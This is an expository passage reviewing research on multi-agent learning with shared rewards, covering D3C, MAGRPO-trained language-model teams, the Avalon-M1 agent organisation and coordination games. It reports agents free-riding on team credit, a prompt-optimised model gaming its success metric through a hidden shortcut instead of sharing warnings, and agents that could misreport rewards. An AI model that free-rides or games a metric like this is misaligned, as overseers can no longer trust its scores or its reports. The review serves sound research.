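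The first test of D3C used a road network with four drivers. Without a certain shortcut, the drivers split evenly over two routes and each needs 65 minutes. Once the shortcut opens, taking it is always faster for a driver if the others' routes stay the same, so all four take it and each needs 80 minutes. Ordinary gradient learners ended at 80 minutes, while agents using D3C averaged close to the optimum over 1,000 runs. D3C agents also had shorter journeys on average than gradient learners in 1,000 random networks with the same paradox. In a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, gradient learners incur losses 10/9 times the optimum, and D3C reduced that ratio to 1.

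Two harder tests used neural networks. In Coins, two agents collect coins on a small grid. Any coin gives 1 to the agent who takes it, but taking a coin of the other agent's type also reduces the other agent's reward by 2. If both agents share a fraction s of their rewards, taking the other's type of coin is worth 1 − 3s to the taker, which is negative once s exceeds a third. Over ten runs, D3C agents came close to the return of agents trained on the total reward. They didn't always stay at that level, and in many settings they swung between cooperating and taking each other's coins.

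In Cleanup, five agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. D3C raised both the total and the individual returns compared with selfish training. Agents trained on the total reward always ended with three eating and two cleaning, so the two cleaners got no apples. D3C agents took turns, and all five benefited. A group that maximises a common payoff may leave some members badly off, which matters if the agents have different owners.

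Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that D3C guarantees only that the total stays the same. A theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite implies that no scheme can conserve the total, be fully efficient, attract every self-interested participant and leave nobody with a reason to deviate, all at the same time. D3C also requires every agent to broadcast its rewards, and an agent that misreported them could presumably profit. The price-of-anarchy bound is only local. An agent whose loss has stopped changing gets no signal to share more unless the designer adds a margin to the rule, so two hunters who have settled on hares might keep hunting them.

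Other schemes differ in who sets the weights and where the reward comes from. According to Gemp and colleagues, the designers of OpenAI Five, a team of five programs that played the video game Dota 2, raised a "team spirit" setting by hand during training until each agent valued all five agents' rewards equally. Learning to Incentivize Others gives each agent a second network that decides how much to reward the others. Its agents need access to one another's policies, and the rewards they give are added to the total rather than taken from any agent, which is harmless in a simulation but not when the rewards are money.

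Even complete sharing can't stop the players of the two-convention game from settling at B, because their payoffs are already equal.

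## Experiments with language-model agents that share a goal

A team of language models with one task reward fits the common-payoff model closely. For example, two models might each write half of a program and both receive a reward of 1 if it passes its tests. Amato describes such a team as a Dec-POMDP, the standard model of a team that acts over time. An agent's observation is the prompt it receives, its action is the complete response it writes, and the dialogue's turn limit sets the number of steps. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) uses the same formulation.

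Language-model agents match the theory less closely in other respects. Because they are trained on human text, two copies of a model start with similar, far-from-random behavior, and the starting point can decide which equilibrium learners reach. The agents can also send messages. In the two-convention game, one message proposing A would be enough to coordinate them if the other agent acted on it. Most deployed teams don't update their weights while they work, so theorems about gradient learning apply to them only if someone trained them together beforehand. Experiments that train a team therefore need to be kept separate from tests of finished models.

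### Training on one team reward

A common training method is multi-agent group relative policy optimisation, or MAGRPO. The team attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward compared with the average across attempts. If a two-agent team earns 1, 0, 0 and 1 in four attempts, training makes both agents' responses in the first and last attempts more likely, even if one agent wrote nothing useful. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which uses MAGRPO as a baseline, starts every role from the same model and then optimises the roles independently on the shared reward.

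Amato equates MAGRPO with the policy gradient method of Peshkin and colleagues, so the agents' separate updates together make one noisy step of gradient ascent on the common payoff. Adding a central critic helped considerably on long tasks with rare rewards but made little difference on short tasks with frequent ones.

Training agents together can bring large gains. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) reports accuracy of 96.0–99.5% on planning tasks, compared with 14–47% for a single-agent baseline. It reports smaller average gains of 3.87–7.62% in coding and 9.0–17.93% in maths. Whether one shared policy or several specialised ones worked better depended on the task.

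In some of these experiments the payoffs are only roughly common. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained models that answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. A trained verifier model scores each answer by estimating whether it is correct. An agent's reward combines the score of its own answer with the scores of everyone's later answers, so its reward in the last round depends only on its own answer. Training the models together improved their joint performance, while training them individually was not enough.

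Park and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small game that resembles a stag hunt. Acting alone pays more at first, but enough collaboration brings both agents a higher reward later. In the simplest version, collaborating is worthwhile if the partner does so with probability at least

(R_ind − R_col) / (R_syn − R_ind),

where the three rewards are for acting alone, for collaborating, and for having collaborated enough. With rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 1, the threshold is one half. In versions with 10 and 20 turns, an agent that optimised against a partner with a fixed 50–70% chance of collaborating tended to avoid collaboration. Two agents at a joint equilibrium collaborated much more. But Park and colleagues computed that equilibrium by working backwards from the last turn, so this comparison doesn't show that learners would find it.

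The team reward can be hard to write down. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) learned one from comparisons between outputs on writing, coding, tool use and travel planning tasks. Their teams performed nearly as well as teams trained on well-defined rewards, but the results depended on which comparisons the data covered.

### Lazy agents

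*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists five recurring failures, including free-riding, in which one agent contributes almost nothing but receives equal credit. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured a clear case of free-riding in ReMA, a system in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns on maths problems. Both agents use the same weights with different instructions, and every turn receives credit for the final answer.

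Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one of the agent's messages and recording how much the next message's probabilities changed. The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly early in training and then fell almost to zero. The agent often left its turn blank or repeated the plan. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven maths benchmarks, for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

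| | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Two agents, prompted without training | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| Two agents, trained with the corrected method | 58.43 | 62.49 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the algorithm dividing each attempt's learning signal by its number of turns. Suppose two correct attempts begin identically, but one takes two turns and the other four. Each turn in the shorter attempt gets twice the weight, so the model learns to prefer short dialogues, and dialogues with a lazy agent tend to be short. They also say the bias favours short attempts when both fail, but the formula implies the opposite, because a larger weight on a failure discourages it more. Their explanation therefore works only to the extent that the model learns from successful attempts.

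The correction removes the division, rewards influential messages and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work. Restoring the division lowered the 7B model's score on one benchmark from 62.5 to 55.0. Dropping the influence reward lowered it to 52.5, so the division is evidently not the whole cause.

An employee who shirks saves effort at colleagues' expense, but an agent with a pure team reward saves nothing by free-riding this way. It free-rides because its learning signal is weak. Suppose a partner solves 90% of tasks alone and 95% with help. The helper would need about 220 attempts with help and 220 without before the difference in success rates reached twice its standard error. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) addresses this by training each agent on its marginal contribution, which is the joint reward minus a comparison outcome.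 If the comparison outcome doesn't depend on what the agent did, subtracting it removes noise without changing the average gradient.

### An organisation of up to nine agents

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger team with no individual credit. Their model has 120 billion parameters, with 12 billion active at a time. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all with the same weights. The agents share files and a message board. For most tasks, the algorithm compared 16 attempts and applied each attempt's advantage to every token that any agent wrote in it. The training covered 147 environments, including software, finance and science. A time limit made parallel work worthwhile, and a penalty discouraged hiring fewer specialists than allowed.

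Averaged over 16 held-out benchmarks and four limits on team size, the score rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. To see what the organisation itself adds, Zarov and colleagues compared the trained model working alone, working with up to eight hires, working alone but forced to write as much as the organisation, and running as eight separate copies with a selector that picks one answer.

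| Benchmark | Alone | Up to eight hires | Alone, extended | Eight separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Web search (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

On benchmarks where the organisation beat the lone agent, letting the lone agent keep working recovered about four fifths of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from writing more, not from coordination. The organisation had a clearer advantage in speed, taking about a third as long as the extended lone agent.

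The command-line result also shows that a team can fall short of its optimum. An organisation's best joint policy should do at least about as well as one agent, because the chief executive can leave the specialists idle and do all the work, but the organisation scored 6.7 points lower than the single agent. Chance may explain part of the gap, and the penalty for hiring too few specialists may have taught the model to hire when it shouldn't.

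Zarov and colleagues did not measure each agent's contribution, so free-riding could have gone unnoticed, but two other measures suggest more involvement. The share of team attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% towards 60%, and the share that included a review of a colleague's work rose from 40% to 67%. Lines of code grew only as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so doubling the specialists added about a third more code. Idle agents could explain this slow growth, but so could tasks that require a fixed amount of code.

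The agents also learned to divide the work differently. In software projects, the share of plans that gave each specialist a component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one main builder, supported by testers and reviewers, rose from 22% to 49%. The agents can take different roles under a shared policy because each agent's prompt contains its own job description. It is less clear how much of this structure came from reinforcement learning, because the designers imposed a chief executive and the model had first imitated 38,374 examples from another language model. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that habits from human text may also have shaped the roles.

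### A shift towards the safe choice

Zarov and colleagues also tested checkpoints from different points in training on games the model had not trained on. In one, eight agents chose between stag and hare in each of three rounds. The stag hunt succeeded only if at least six agents joined, while hare guaranteed a payoff of 4. As training went on, the share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three.

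Selfishness doesn't seem to be the reason, since explicitly self-interested language in the agents' reasoning did not increase. The share of agents that mentioned the guaranteed payoff did rise, from 84% to 96–100%, and agents that had seen a hunt fail argued that too few others would join the next one. If each of the eight agents had independently chosen stag with 56% probability, hunts would have succeeded 24% of the time, but they actually succeeded 49% of the time. Stag choices were therefore concentrated in certain groups or rounds, as one would expect if agents reacted to earlier rounds.

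Like other stag hunts, this game is not common-payoff. The result shows that training on a collective reward doesn't reliably make agents trust one another in a new game. It doesn't show that the model settled on poor equilibria in its training tasks, where scores rose. In a public goods game, where contributing has a private cost, average contributions peaked at 81% of the endowment, fell to 31% and recovered to about half. When the agents could punish one another, contributions stayed at 94–97%.

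### Costly queries and hidden shortcuts

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, separates private from social objectives in one game. Each of two agents must finally choose an option in its own case, and the option that looks best is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can discover this, by paying for a query and giving up a small local job. It can then post a warning. The team's score is

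0.35L + 0.15F + 0.50T − 0.10Q,

where L, F and Q are the shares of agents that complete the local job, make the right final choice and make a query. T is 1 if both final choices are right and 0 otherwise.

If both agents receive this score, the game is common-payoff. Suppose they use every warning correctly and otherwise pick the option that looks best:

| | Agent 2 queries | Agent 2 does the local job |
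|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 queries | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Agent 1 does the local job | 0.20 | 0.35 |

This game also has two conventions. Querying is better for the team only if the partner queries more than 30% of the time. Nine of the 14 open-weight models that Malenfant tested queried less often than that before any further training. Two copies of such a model, learning by small gradient steps on this score, would start in the basin of attraction of the worse convention.

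Demonstrations can give agents a better starting policy. Training SmolLM3-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to imitate scripted examples of querying, warning and choosing raised its team success rate from 0.9% to 64.7%. Reinforcement learning without the demonstrations left the rate near its original level, although that training rewarded target actions rather than the team score.

The incentives change if each agent counts its own job, final choice and query cost, plus an equal share of the team bonus. When the query cost is between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents do better if both query than if neither does, but each gains by leaving the querying to the other. GPT-5.6 Sol queried 98.9% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. It therefore switched near the point where mutual querying stops being worthwhile, not where free-riding becomes advantageous. Another model, Fable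 5, queried only 5.6% of the time at a cost of 0.15 and mostly did the safe local job.

Malenfant isolated the private incentive by scripting the partner so that the tested agent's query always made the team succeed. The agent received a share α of a team benefit worth 1 in total. Querying at cost k therefore raised the agent's own payoff only if α was above 0.35 + k, though it was worthwhile for the team at every cost tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched between querying and not querying at points that were, on average, within 0.013 to 0.030 of this boundary. Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying lowered its own payoff, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. This version of the game is not common-payoff, so a model that declines to query may simply be following the objective it received.

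A team's success rate also may not show how the team succeeds. An automatic method for rewriting prompts, which did not change the model's weights, raised Muse Spark 1.1's team success rate from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompts were based on a pattern across episodes: the option that looks best is the unsafe one, so choose the second best. When Malenfant removed this pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5%, and when the worst-looking option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. With its original prompt, the model succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time in the same two tests.

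High success therefore masked a lack of coordination, but the shortcut is still team-optimal under the original rules. Two agents that do their local jobs and use it can score 1.00, compared with 0.55 for querying. The shortcut is a problem only for someone who wants the agents to exchange information. Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, evaluates prompts on sets of cases that look identical but have different hidden unsafe options, so no fixed guess works in all of them. The policies it produced kept querying in all three versions of the game.

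### Conventions from pretraining

Agents that never trained together may still share conventions because they learned from similar text. Suppose two players who cannot communicate win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Every match wins the same prize, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100 because these numbers stand out. Economists call such choices focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 trained models on common-payoff matching games like this one.

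They used 28 questions that researchers had earlier put to groups of about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their measure is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. If ten players choose among five options and split 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the probability that two of them match is 32/90, and the score is 1.78.

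Models matched more often than people when simply told to pick an answer. When told to coordinate, they remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they chose central options too often. People seem to have used cultural associations that the models missed. Telling the models to choose the most culturally relevant option brought them up to or above the human level on both sets.

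Longer reasoning did not improve coordination. One model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list, a rule that works if both players see the same order, but Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the options. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups, much as reinforcement learners often do better with partners from their own training run. Pretraining can thus break ties that Other-Play cannot, because Other-Play deliberately ignores labels, but it does so reliably only between agents that find the same things conspicuous.

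The ability to coordinate also differs from the willingness to accept a lower payoff in order to cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games. Their coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, while their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Averaging a model's results across coordination and cooperation games would therefore reveal little about how it behaves in a common-payoff team.

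### Economic games as a forecast of teamwork

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested whether simple games can predict how well a model works in a team. They had 41 open-weight models play six games about effort, shared resources and public goods. None of the games is common-payoff. The closest is the weakest-link game, in which ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and player i receives

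2 × (lowest effort of all) − (player i's own effort).

Any effort level that all ten choose is an equilibrium, and everyone does best when all choose 10. But the private cost of effort makes high effort risky. If all the players are at the same level, raising one's effort by one unit increases one's expected payoff only if the probability that the other nine all do the same is above 1/2. If each player received the team's average payoff instead, the extra unit would cost each player only 0.1, and a probability above 1/20 would be enough. A model that chooses low effort in the original game might therefore choose high effort in a common-payoff version.

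Kumar and colleagues then tested the same models on data analysis. Four teams of two or three agents, all running the same model, worked in sequence on a scientific report and shared one budget. This task is closer to a common-payoff game because the agents produce one report and have no separate rewards. A judging model scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

Models that exerted more effort in the weakest-link game wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and lower in quality. An increase of one standard deviation in effort was associated with changes of +0.019 in accuracy, −0.039 in quality and −0.096 in completeness, on scales from 0 to 1. The most consistent predictor was how much a model withdrew in a game where players draw on a common pool to improve their own part of a joint product. Models that withdrew more did worse on all three measures.

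These are associations across models, not effects of cooperation. Kumar and colleagues controlled for size and several ability tests, but the game scores still take only 41 distinct values, one per model. Their regression has no separate term for each model, so its 3,473 experimental conditions make the estimates look more certain than they are. Two versions of the same resource game, with and without punishment, have large coefficients of opposite sign for quality, −0.520 and +0.651. This pattern often appears when a regression cannot separate closely related predictors.

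Prompting changed behaviour in the games more than in the science task. Prompting agents to reason about what the others were thinking moved their play closer to the best joint outcome. In the science task, the same kind of prompt improved completeness but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.
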